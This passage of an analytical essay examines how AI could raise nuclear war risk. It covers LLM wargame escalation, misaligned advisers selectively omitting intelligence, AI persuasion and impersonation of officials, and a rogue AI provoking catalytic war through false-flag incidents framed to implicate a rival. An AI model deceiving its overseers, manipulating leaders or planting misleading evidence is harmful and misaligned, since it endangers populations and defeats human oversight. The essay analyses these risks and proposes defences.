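Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent, saw tactical nuclear use, which means limited use against military targets. This is a share of games, although a reader might take Singer's statement that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time" to mean a share of their decisions. Individual models reached tactical nuclear use in between 64 and 86 per cent of their games. Payne also counted every game that reached 450 or more on a scale of escalation, and some options above 450 are threats, such as a "strategic nuclear threat" at 850. A random accident sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and only one of those wars was a model's choice.

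The rules probably made escalation more attractive too. The side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a model trying to win would learn little about the value of restraint. Even so, no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing.

Two of Payne's other findings matter more for a real crisis. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a model that seems cautious in tests without time pressure may behave differently when time is short. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than announced. This resembles an adviser earning trust on small matters and then abusing it on large ones. However, Claude was bluffing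 an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, which is very different from deceiving the people it works for. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the study.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, co-authored two similar studies in 2024. As Payne summarises them, one found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The other compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers worded the scenario.

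*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports less dramatic results from a different approach. Keay simulated a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. Keay gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and ran the simulations hundreds of times. Nuclear use, when it occurred, was usually limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. The model tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war, well before the state's survival was in question.

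Keay's results come from his own scenarios, not from a reanalysis of Payne's games. The two sets of results conflict less than the headlines suggest, since Payne's models also seldom chose all-out war, though even limited strikes are a use of nuclear weapons. A model trained on decades of writing about limited nuclear war may also repeat strategists' beliefs, whether or not they are true. If Keay is right about when leaders would first use nuclear weapons, an AI could push a president towards using them by exaggerating battlefield losses, without ever mentioning nuclear weapons.

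None of these simulations tested an AI adviser. A model playing a leader tries to beat an opponent, and the software carries out whatever the model chooses. An adviser's recommendation has no effect unless someone accepts it, and that person may reject it for moral or political reasons that no game includes. But an adviser can also shape what a real leader knows, which a simulated leader can't do. Payne's results show what models may prefer when they play to win, and Tao's suggest how often people might follow a bad recommendation. Multiplying the two would not give the risk of an AI adviser, because Payne's models were never asked for advice and Tao's "AI" never chose what to say.

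### The case for AI advisers

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, examined AI as a "trusted adviser" after three RAND workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. Participants disagreed about whether leaders would ever accept a computer's advice on nuclear war. Geist and Lohn noticed that younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea. They thought it reasonable to expect such an adviser by 2040 and warned that people might trust it without good reason because it had succeeded at other tasks.

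But they also argued that a proven adviser could make nuclear war less likely by reducing human error and the risk that one side misjudges the other. Human advisers get tired, defend their own departments and repeat what the president wants to hear. An AI could check which satellite a report came from as carefully at four in the morning as at noon. It could also point out that the proposed plan depends on a rival not responding, or that the country could still retaliate after waiting another ten minutes because its submarines are safe.

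Geist and Lohn argue that human advisers have no real nuclear war to learn from either, in reply to the common objection that an AI lacks such experience. They expect the danger to be greatest soon after militaries adopt a new capability, when its errors are still unfamiliar, and think AI advisers might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Even then, they note, a state confident in its ability to predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

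Keay more modestly proposes using AI to work through possibly millions of ways a war might develop, rather than to predict one, so that leaders could see which steps tend to get out of control. He thinks refusing this help would itself be risky, because strategists otherwise rely on a few historical crises and a limited number of war games. Staff could do most of this work in peacetime, with months to look for omissions, which makes it much safer than asking an AI for a recommendation with minutes left.

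Experiments have not yet tested the benefits of AI advice as directly as its dangers. In Tao's final crisis, the AI's advice always favoured war. The opposite experiment would show people frightening indicators while an AI correctly advised them to wait. If such advice reduced launches as much as bad advice increased them, the effect of AI advisers would depend mainly on how often their advice was good.

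This calculation would not cover a misaligned adviser, because its errors would not be random. An ordinary model that is right 99 per cent of the time might be wrong on any question, and most questions do not concern nuclear war. A misaligned model could be right just as often and be wrong only on the question that mattered for its aims.

### Harm without a hostile aim

An AI could make a war more likely without having any goal that the war would serve. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that current systems could do this by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up cycles of escalation, and flooding leaders with information. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for research on "psychic numbing", the way people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the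 number of lives at stake. In the Texas National Security Review in 2025, Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford, examined the drawbacks and benefits of AI in nuclear operations.

These three mechanisms can strengthen one another. A leader with too much to read needs summaries, and a faster crisis leaves less time to check them. A summary that gives the expected deaths as one figure in a table of options may also worsen psychic numbing. All of this could happen even if the AI did exactly what its designers wanted.

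A misaligned adviser is harder to detect if well-meaning systems also leave out doubts and overload their users, because a deliberate omission then looks like an ordinary fault. Officials who discovered that a summary had left out the closed radar would probably report a software problem, and they would usually be right.

A second AI could look for such omissions, but only if it didn't start from the first one's conclusions. Tao also gave the fifth crisis to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models several generations old. Without AI advice, neither launched in any of ten runs. With advice from the AI that had been reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation cited dangerous-looking indicators and did not mention the advice. So asking a model for its reasons may not reveal what influenced it. Tao recommends running different systems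 in parallel, without letting one read another's output.

People could also check the reports that the AI discarded. Suppose it passes on 500 of the night's 1,000 reports, and an official reads ten of the rest, picked at random by a method the AI cannot influence. If the AI selected fairly, one would expect half of the discarded reports to be alarming, and the chance that all ten would be reassuring is then about one in a thousand. Ten reassuring reports would therefore be a strong reason to distrust the summary, whether a hidden aim or a badly written instruction had skewed it.

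## Persuading, deceiving and impersonating officials

Officials can sample the reports that the government's own AI discards, but this does not protect them against an outside AI that contacts them directly. Such an AI could try to persuade the people who shape a nuclear decision, lie to them, or impersonate someone they trust.

### Four ways to change someone's mind

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as changing a person's belief, position or opinion. This covers honest argument as well as lies. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's judgement, for instance by withholding facts they would want or playing on their fears. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. For a machine, "deliberately" means only that it chose its words because they would produce that belief. Impersonation is deception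 about who is speaking.

These categories overlap. In the earlier example, an adviser passes on only the five alarming reports out of ten. This is honest advocacy, like a lawyer's speech, if the adviser labels them "the case for expecting an attack". Presenting them as a summary of the night's intelligence is both manipulation and deception, because the reader will wrongly believe that nothing important is missing.

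A flattering assistant is harder to classify. A model that agrees with a minister every day for months may never say anything false, and it may flatter only because its training rewarded answers that users liked. It would be manipulating the minister if it flattered to build trust that it could use later. But flattery does not necessarily push people to extremes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, found that an AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, yet people's decisions moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The experiment did not test months of use.

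A forged voice on the telephone is impersonation even if every word it speaks is true.

### Ordinary telephones and television

None of these methods requires access to a launch network, because leaders and their staff use the same phones and news channels as everyone else. In November 2008, gunmen attacked hotels and other sites in Mumbai over three days, and Washington feared a war between India and Pakistan. US officials interviewed for the Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis* said that they had little intelligence for the first two days and that government task forces were watching CNN. It was Thanksgiving, and the senior State Department official for the region was in a house in the West Virginia woods with only Gmail and a phone. A fake email or news clip could have reached him even if the missile silos were cut off from outside networks.

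### Experiments on persuasion

In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 16 points, or by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed.

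Much of the models' persuasiveness seemed to come from facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to supply plenty of information were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The instructions to supply information also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But another model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information. An AI with hidden aims might therefore gain little from lying if it had enough true material to choose from.

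Salvi and colleagues tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it can tailor its arguments to a person. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, politics and similar details, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those details, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's. But in an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers withdrew their claim that the details had made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the difference between GPT-4 with and without them was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). In the British study, personal details added less than half a point on average. Neither experiment gave a model anything like the decades of speeches and interviews available about a head of state.

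*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

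AI's advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether listeners suspected lying had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

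Model refusals are a weak safeguard, at least in ordinary politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models agreed in every conversation to argue their assigned side on immigration or the minimum wage.

### Would it work on officials?

All these experiments used volunteers from the public, and none involved a decision about war. There is some reason to think the results would also apply to officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects on political elites and ordinary citizens and found a significant difference in only 19, as Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in a replication of his work. However, experiments on elites tend to be small, so they could easily miss a real difference.

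Expertise seems to help people resist AI a little. In the debaters' study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Military training may help too. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were less likely than the public to follow a machine that was wrong, and recommend repeating the test with mid-career and senior officers, who would be closer to a nuclear decision.

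Officials can also consult colleagues, which the volunteers could not do during their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already trusts. A president, for example, might have known a defence secretary for twenty years.

Time pressure could make an AI more or less persuasive. The conversations with debaters and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, most of the 22 minutes that a president might have at most after a warning of intercontinental missiles. If the president could take in only a few sentences, the AI couldn't use the speed that made it more persuasive than the debaters. But the president would also have less time to check those sentences, and even without that speed the debaters were fairly persuasive.

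A change of opinion also doesn't reliably predict what someone will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But its effects on attitudes were not correlated with its effects on actions. Signing a petition takes almost no effort and carries little risk, so this result is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to order a nuclear strike. It is more relevant to small steps, such as an aide agreeing to put a call through.

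### The hoax call of November 2008

An impostor can influence officials without a persuasive argument. Late on 28 November 2008, during the Mumbai attacks, someone telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, senior staff skipped the usual checks because of the tension and put the call through. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against those behind the attacks.

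Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert, and fighters flew patrols with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and a special plane collected the foreign minister from Delhi. A senior security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Dawn's account mentions no change to Pakistan's nuclear forces, but US officials feared that Pakistan might attack first to prevent an Indian strike.

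Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, could not reach Mukherjee by phone. She later wrote that this made her nervous, because he might have been avoiding her while India prepared for war. When they spoke, he denied making the call and asked whether he would be away from Delhi if war were about to begin. By late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the call, the alarm had faded.

A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said he used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card and first called Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. An operator began checking his identity and promised that the minister would call back. Sheikh then reached Zardari and the head of Pakistan's army. He also tried to call Rice, but American security checks stopped him. US officials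 told the Stimson Center that the White House switchboard had blocked a suspicious call to President Bush from the same man.

Other accounts conflict with this one. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified the call and that it came from the Indian foreign ministry's number (Dawn, 2008). Investigators later concluded that the call from that number was India's own attempt to check on the hoaxer. If so, a sensible precaution by India may have made the hoax look genuine to Pakistani officials. An Indian official added to the confusion by telling US officials that Mukherjee had made the call, then retracting this two days later, according to a US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* series.

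In her memoir, as quoted by Oneindia (2011), Rice gives another explanation. Mukherjee told her that he had spoken sternly to Pakistan's foreign minister in a real conversation, and that the minister had misread his words. But according to the embassy cable, Mukherjee made no threats in that conversation, and the Pakistani minister reportedly confirmed this. The hoax is more likely, mainly because American officials separately remembered similar calls to their own leaders. The caller's identity is less certain, and Pakistan's military spokesman said he could not believe that such a call had reached the army chief.

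Sheikh, if it was he, had no AI and no access to any military computer. He needed only a phone and a crisis.

### The voice of Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone created an account on the messaging app Signal named "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate the US secretary of state's voice. According to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them. American officials thought the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). Published reports do not say that any of the five were deceived.

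The Rubio impostor got less far than the 2008 hoaxer, perhaps partly because there was no crisis to make people hurry. An impostor also cannot answer awkward questions in a voicemail. But AI lets an impostor try many people with little effort. If each office stopped 95 per cent of impostors and the attempts were independent, a caller who tried twenty offices would have a 64 per cent chance of getting through to at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, a failed attempt can alert the other offices. The State Department warned every American embassy and consulate about the Rubio impostor, but more than two weeks after the impersonation had begun.

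### Deepfakes and nuclear decisions

In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Erin Dumbacher argues that deepfakes, which are convincing fake or altered videos, images or recordings, could lead to nuclear use. She gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. In 2022 a widely shared video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and in 2023 a fake broadcast led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a full mobilisation. In a more extreme case, she writes, a deepfake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy's first strike had begun. AI software that analyses intelligence could also raise a false alarm about a mobilisation or a dirty bomb. She wants humans to keep control of early warning systems until engineers can prevent such errors.

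A deepfake alone would probably not convince a leader that missiles were in the air, at least in a country with its own satellites and radars, because officers would check them. A deepfake would be more useful for faking a rival's intentions, which sensors cannot detect. Human control of the warning system would not prevent this, since the forgery could reach the leader some other way.

A forged threat could still affect how officers read their sensors. In the earlier example of a two-week crisis, one sensor's report raised the probability of an attack from 0.015 per cent to about 13 per cent. Suppose officers had first heard what sounded like the rival's leader promising to strike, and had raised their estimate tenfold, to 0.15 per cent. The same report would then raise it to 60 per cent, even though nobody had tampered with the sensor.

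### Influence over months and deception in minutes

An AI could also change a leader's opinion of a rival over months of ordinary conversation. In the British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. Suppose an assistant moved a leader 10 points a month towards believing that a rival was planning war, and 40 per cent of any shift remained from one month to the next. The total would level off at about 17 points (10 + 4 + 1.6 and so on).

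That total might be too low, because shifts in opinion seem to fade more slowly after the first month. If 40 per cent of a shift carried over from each month to the next, only about 1 per cent would be left after five months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debaters' study again after five to ten months, 14 per cent of AI's original effect remained, or 1.9 points out of 12.9. But people might also tire of hearing the same case every month, which would lower the total. Researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

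Colleagues and events have many chances to contradict slow influence, but nobody may ever think to check. A deception during a crisis rests on one or two claims that a single phone call might disprove, but it only has to last until the leader decides. The false belief in Islamabad lasted about a day, which was long enough for fighters to be put in the air and for Rice to find Mukherjee. After a missile warning, a deception might only need to last twenty minutes. A leader who had heard for months that a rival was reckless would also be more likely to believe a forged threat from that rival.

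### Defences, and what happens if everyone uses the same AI

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses | If one AI serves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on an authenticated line | A forged voice or account | Bad advice from a genuine colleague | Works if the person who answers has first-hand knowledge |
| Several advisers with separate sources | A falsehood that reached only one of them | A falsehood in news they all follow | Fails, because their sources are no longer separate |
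| Records of where each item came from | Altered recordings and reports of unknown origin | A one-sided selection of genuine reports | Fails if the AI also writes the records |
| Warnings about AI persuasion | Some persuasion by an AI that people know they are using | An AI that people take for a human | Helps less if nobody knows what the AI wants |

Calling back is the best-tested of these defences, because Mukherjee's operator reportedly did it in 2008 and Zardari's staff did not. Pakistan's normal procedure was to take down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission, and only then return the call. The number must come from the government's own records, since an impostor would supply one that leads back to them. An authenticated line goes further by using codes or dedicated equipment to prove which office is at the other end, as hotlines between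 states are meant to do, but the person speaking may still be poorly informed.

Calling back also fails if nobody answers. Mukherjee was away from Delhi for innocent reasons, but his silence looked to Rice like a sign of war. Governments can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance who will take calls when a leader is travelling or asleep. If an AI system handled the switchboard, it could also prevent calls from getting through.

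Having several advisers protects a leader only if they get their information from different sources. Similarly, a second official's consent to a launch adds little if both officials have read the same briefing. If five advisers all ask the same AI the same question, the leader might hear five people agree and take that as proof. An AI could produce some of this effect without hidden aims, since the flattering assistant described earlier also made people's decisions more alike.

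Records of origin would let an official trace a claim back to a particular satellite, agent or telephone call. A digital signature could show that a recording came from a ministry and that nobody had changed it since. A missing signature would prove little during a crisis, when genuine footage often comes from strangers' phones. The records also have to be kept where the AI can't write or alter them. If it writes both the summary and the list of sources, an official who checks one against the other is still relying on the AI.

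*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that simple warnings offer some protection. Participants read that AI models can have motives other than accuracy and may present information selectively. Some also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue for. Nobody could tell an official which side a misaligned AI was arguing for if its own developers did not know its aims.

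A government could also limit how much an AI adviser writes. In the debaters' study, limiting the models to human length and speed cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and removed their advantage over the coached debaters. Staff could also check the smaller number of claims more easily. But a short briefing leaves more out, so someone who does not use the same AI would still need to see the briefing's source material.

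## Provoking war between nuclear rivals

An AI that cannot reach a president directly could still try to provoke him by causing an incident that he would blame on another nuclear state. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small country might do this to the two superpowers. They called the result a catalytic war, after chemical catalysts, which set off a reaction between other substances and come out unchanged.

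### From Herman Kahn to James Johnson

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960) described catalytic war in *The Arms Race and Its Hazards* as a war between the two major powers that a third party deliberately starts for its own reasons. In the usual version, a country ranked third or lower gets the top two to destroy each other so that it can move up two places. Kahn thought this the least likely of the five ways he listed that a nuclear war might begin. It would be so dangerous for the country that started it that he could hardly believe a government would go through with it. He also expected the superpowers to build slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them", which an outsider would find hard to push into war.

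He took the risk from a desperate country more seriously than the risk from an ambitious one. He suggested that if India were losing a war against China, it might see a US strike on China and Russia as its only hope and be willing to use any method to bring one about. He also defined catalytic war more loosely, as any use of military or diplomatic power to drag in larger nations. By that definition the First World War was catalytic, because Serbia and Austria set it off and Russia's defensive mobilisation then triggered Germany's.

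Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, observed that writers on deterrence mentioned catalytic war only as an afterthought, and he did not argue that it deserved more attention. He thought the main danger by far was a limited war that the losing side escalated.

*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revived the idea that a third party could provoke a nuclear war between rivals. It argues that provoking such a war is becoming a more realistic option for a terrorist group than getting a bomb. A shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with a false news story from 2016, which said that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence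 ministry said the story was fiction, and the incident did not escalate.

In Johnson's scenarios, the third party is a state or a group of people using AI as a tool. A misaligned AI would itself be the third party, and Kahn's reasons for optimism apply less well to it. It would have no cities to lose, although it might need a working power grid. The nuclear forces it would be trying to provoke also have fewer checks on launching than Kahn hoped, since the United States can still launch on warning of an attack.

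### Catalytic war, inadvertent escalation and false flags

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state misreads its rival's moves, and it doesn't require a third party. A government might send its mobile missiles into the forest to protect them, and its rival might conclude that it was about to fire them. Johnson treats this danger separately in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021).

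A false-flag attack is one that the attacker disguises as someone else's. Such attacks are often not meant to start a war. A spy agency, for example, might plant evidence pointing to another country to avoid blame for a theft. A catalytic war can also begin without any disguise. In one of Kahn's examples, China truthfully tells Russia that it will attack the United States the next day, and argues that Russia may as well join in because the Americans will strike it anyway.

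In practice, one of these routes could lead to another. An AI might stage a false-flag attack that led two governments to misread each other's genuine precautions. Kahn's definition would not cover an AI that alarmed a government only as a side effect of some other plan, but officials would have the same trouble working out who was behind the incident.

### Satellites with two jobs

Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, satellites and networks, an overlap specialists call entanglement. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, James Acton (2018) argues that conventional weapons can increasingly threaten command equipment in space or far from any likely battlefield, and that much of this equipment serves both kinds of force.

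Acton's main example is American missile-warning satellites. Because they also warn American forces abroad of shorter-range missiles, China or Russia would have a good military reason to attack them in a conventional war. Washington might then think the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike, when the enemy only wanted its conventional missiles to get through. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", and in his talk *Nuclear Entanglement* (2018) he described such attacks on nuclear command as "incidental". Acton (2019) explains in *For Better or for Worse* that they would weaken the target's nuclear command system whatever the attacker intended.

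The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review made a major non-nuclear attack on US warning or command systems more dangerous by stating that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response.

Acton is writing about states that are already at war. Entanglement means that a third party could cause nuclear alarm without attacking the best-guarded nuclear systems, since attacking a satellite that carries mostly ordinary military traffic might be enough. However, a government that knows this should also find it odd for a cautious rival to attack such a satellite in peacetime. Suspecting the rival would be much more natural once fighting had begun.

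### From an incident to a rival's response

Imagine a crisis over Taiwan in which an American satellite that serves both kinds of force goes silent.

1. **An ambiguous incident.** The cause could be a fault, a solar storm, a Chinese attack or an intruder of another kind. Engineers might need days to find out.
2. **Attribution to the rival.** China has a motive and the means, and American officials have spent the week expecting it to do something like this.
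3. **A countermeasure.** The United States disperses its bombers, sends more submarines to sea and disables a Chinese satellite in return. American officials regard all this as restrained.
4. **The rival's response.** China did not touch the first satellite, so it sees an unprovoked attack and a nuclear force getting ready. It moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, which American officials take as proof that they were right.

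An AI would have to act only at the first step. In 1960, Kahn described the last two steps as a chain of self-fulfilling prophecies, which he considered the greatest danger of false alarms. Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet official, had described the same danger to the UN Security Council in 1958. He said that if American and Soviet bombers took off on false alarms and met over the Arctic, each side would naturally conclude that a real attack was under way.

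After the third step, the belief that the two countries are attacking each other has become true. Even if investigators then proved that an AI had silenced the first satellite, China would still have lost a satellite to the United States. Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the third party hits both states and each blames the other. Neither government would then believe the other's complaints, because each would know that it had been attacked itself.

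### Why the rival gets the blame

Suppose American officials initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that China caused the incident and a 1 per cent chance that a rogue AI did. If the evidence then rules out every other explanation but fits these two equally well, the odds are still 10 to 1. Officials would be about 91 per cent sure that China was responsible (10 ÷ 11), although none of the evidence favoured China over the AI as the explanation.

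They would have made no mistake in their reasoning. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, all of them invented.

| Assumption | Odds, China against everything else | Probability that China did it |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| A crisis has raised the initial suspicion of China to 30% | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| Earlier incidents have raised the initial suspicion of a rogue AI to 5% | 10 to 5 | 67% |
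| A fault or criminals, initially at 9%, also fit the evidence | 10 to 10 | 50% |
| The evidence is ten times likelier if an AI did it | 10 to 10 | 50% |

An AI that wanted China to be blamed would try to prevent the last case by leaving traces like those of Chinese hackers. It would have less control over the second-to-last case, in which officials avoid ruling out ordinary explanations too early. Keeping those explanations open takes little effort and lowers officials' confidence that China was responsible as much as strong technical evidence would.

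A 91 per cent probability that China was responsible might justify a protest or sanctions, but it is a poor basis for a military attack because it means attacking the wrong country about one time in eleven. Officials rarely put a number on such a judgement, however, and those who feel they have to respond could accept "almost certainly China" as good enough.

### RAND's cyber-crisis exercise

In 2025, RAND tested how people would respond in such a case. Smith and colleagues ran a two-hour exercise four times, with a total of about fifty people playing the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players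 learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. The players also favoured more aggressive responses because they were uncertain about further attacks, which is worrying because a rogue AI could keep attacking.

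They did find some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military command systems and isolating data centres that an intruder might have taken over. These steps would buy time without threatening anyone.

The exercise shows what experienced people think they would need, but not how often a real government would blame the wrong state. The organisers told the players halfway through who was responsible, but a real president might never get such a briefing. The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they probably thought of a rogue AI sooner than officials in a real crisis would.

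*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials. The attackers in these exercises were instead criminals using a fictional AI model whose development a government had supported. An investigator who traced such an attack to the model might well accuse that government, even though it had no part in the attack.

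Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments and companies had no shared definition of losing control of an AI and no clear threshold for treating it as an emergency. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such incidents. Reports made before an attack could greatly help officials identify who or what was responsible. If a company loses control of a model and says nothing for a week, officials investigating a failed satellite will go on treating a rogue AI as a 1 per cent possibility.

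### Attacking a rival's AI project

A government might also attack a rival because of what the rival's AI could become. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power can safely let another build a superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and a rival that kept control could dominate everyone else. The paper predicts that each state will therefore threaten to sabotage the others' projects. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says the term already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

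The sabotage would begin with spying and secret interference in a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to missiles, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want states to keep such a conflict limited by making these stages known in advance, improving their cyber options so that nobody needs missiles, building data centres far from cities and accepting inspections.

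The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear state threatens to respond to an attack that everyone would recognise, whereas here a state threatens to strike before a breakthrough that it can't see from outside and whose timing it might misjudge by years. A misaligned AI could exploit this uncertainty by feeding a spy agency exaggerated reports of the rival's progress. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which would help to hide sabotage. That unpredictability could also make a government suspect sabotage when a run had failed for ordinary reasons. If anyone fired a missile at a data centre, the target country could not tell from radar whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

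*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks associated with an AI race. If states believe the winner will dominate the world, they have a reason to go to war before an adversary wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. They think deterrence might help if governments designed it carefully, but they put more hope in cooperation.

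Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, have similar doubts. Warheads are an old and fairly simple technology, and even a very capable AI would struggle to find submarines in a noisy ocean. A country that lost the AI race might therefore still be able to deter an invasion. They also say the weapons "cannot be directly hacked", but the record of American networks doesn't justify that much confidence. Governments that still feared losing their deterrent might give more officers the authority to launch, or build systems that retaliate automatically, and either would make an accidental launch more likely. An AI could therefore increase that risk just by convincing a government that its deterrent was about to fail.

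### Would leaders wait?

On 9 March 2022, India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake during maintenance. The missile flew for less than seven minutes, landed about 120 kilometres inside the country and killed nobody. India took two days to admit publicly that it had launched the missile by accident, and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

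Pakistan did not fire back after the Indian missile strike, even though the two nuclear rivals had fought several wars. It is hard to say how reassuring this is. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because a first assessment suggested that something was wrong with the Indian launch. India reportedly did not use the hotline between the two armies to explain.

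Pakistan probably held back because the missile was alone and had no live warhead, it hit nothing important, and there was no crisis that would have given India a reason to attack. Only some of these conditions would hold in a crisis. When the two countries fought for four days in May 2025, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the military had less than a minute to judge whether one of them was nuclear. A stray missile during the fighting would have looked like the others, and Pakistan might have taken an Indian apology for a trick.

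The 2022 case was also easier to resolve than one caused by an AI would be. Pakistan could see where the missile came from, and India's government could ask its own air force what had happened. If an AI had used a government's systems, that government might not know what had happened and could only deny responsibility.

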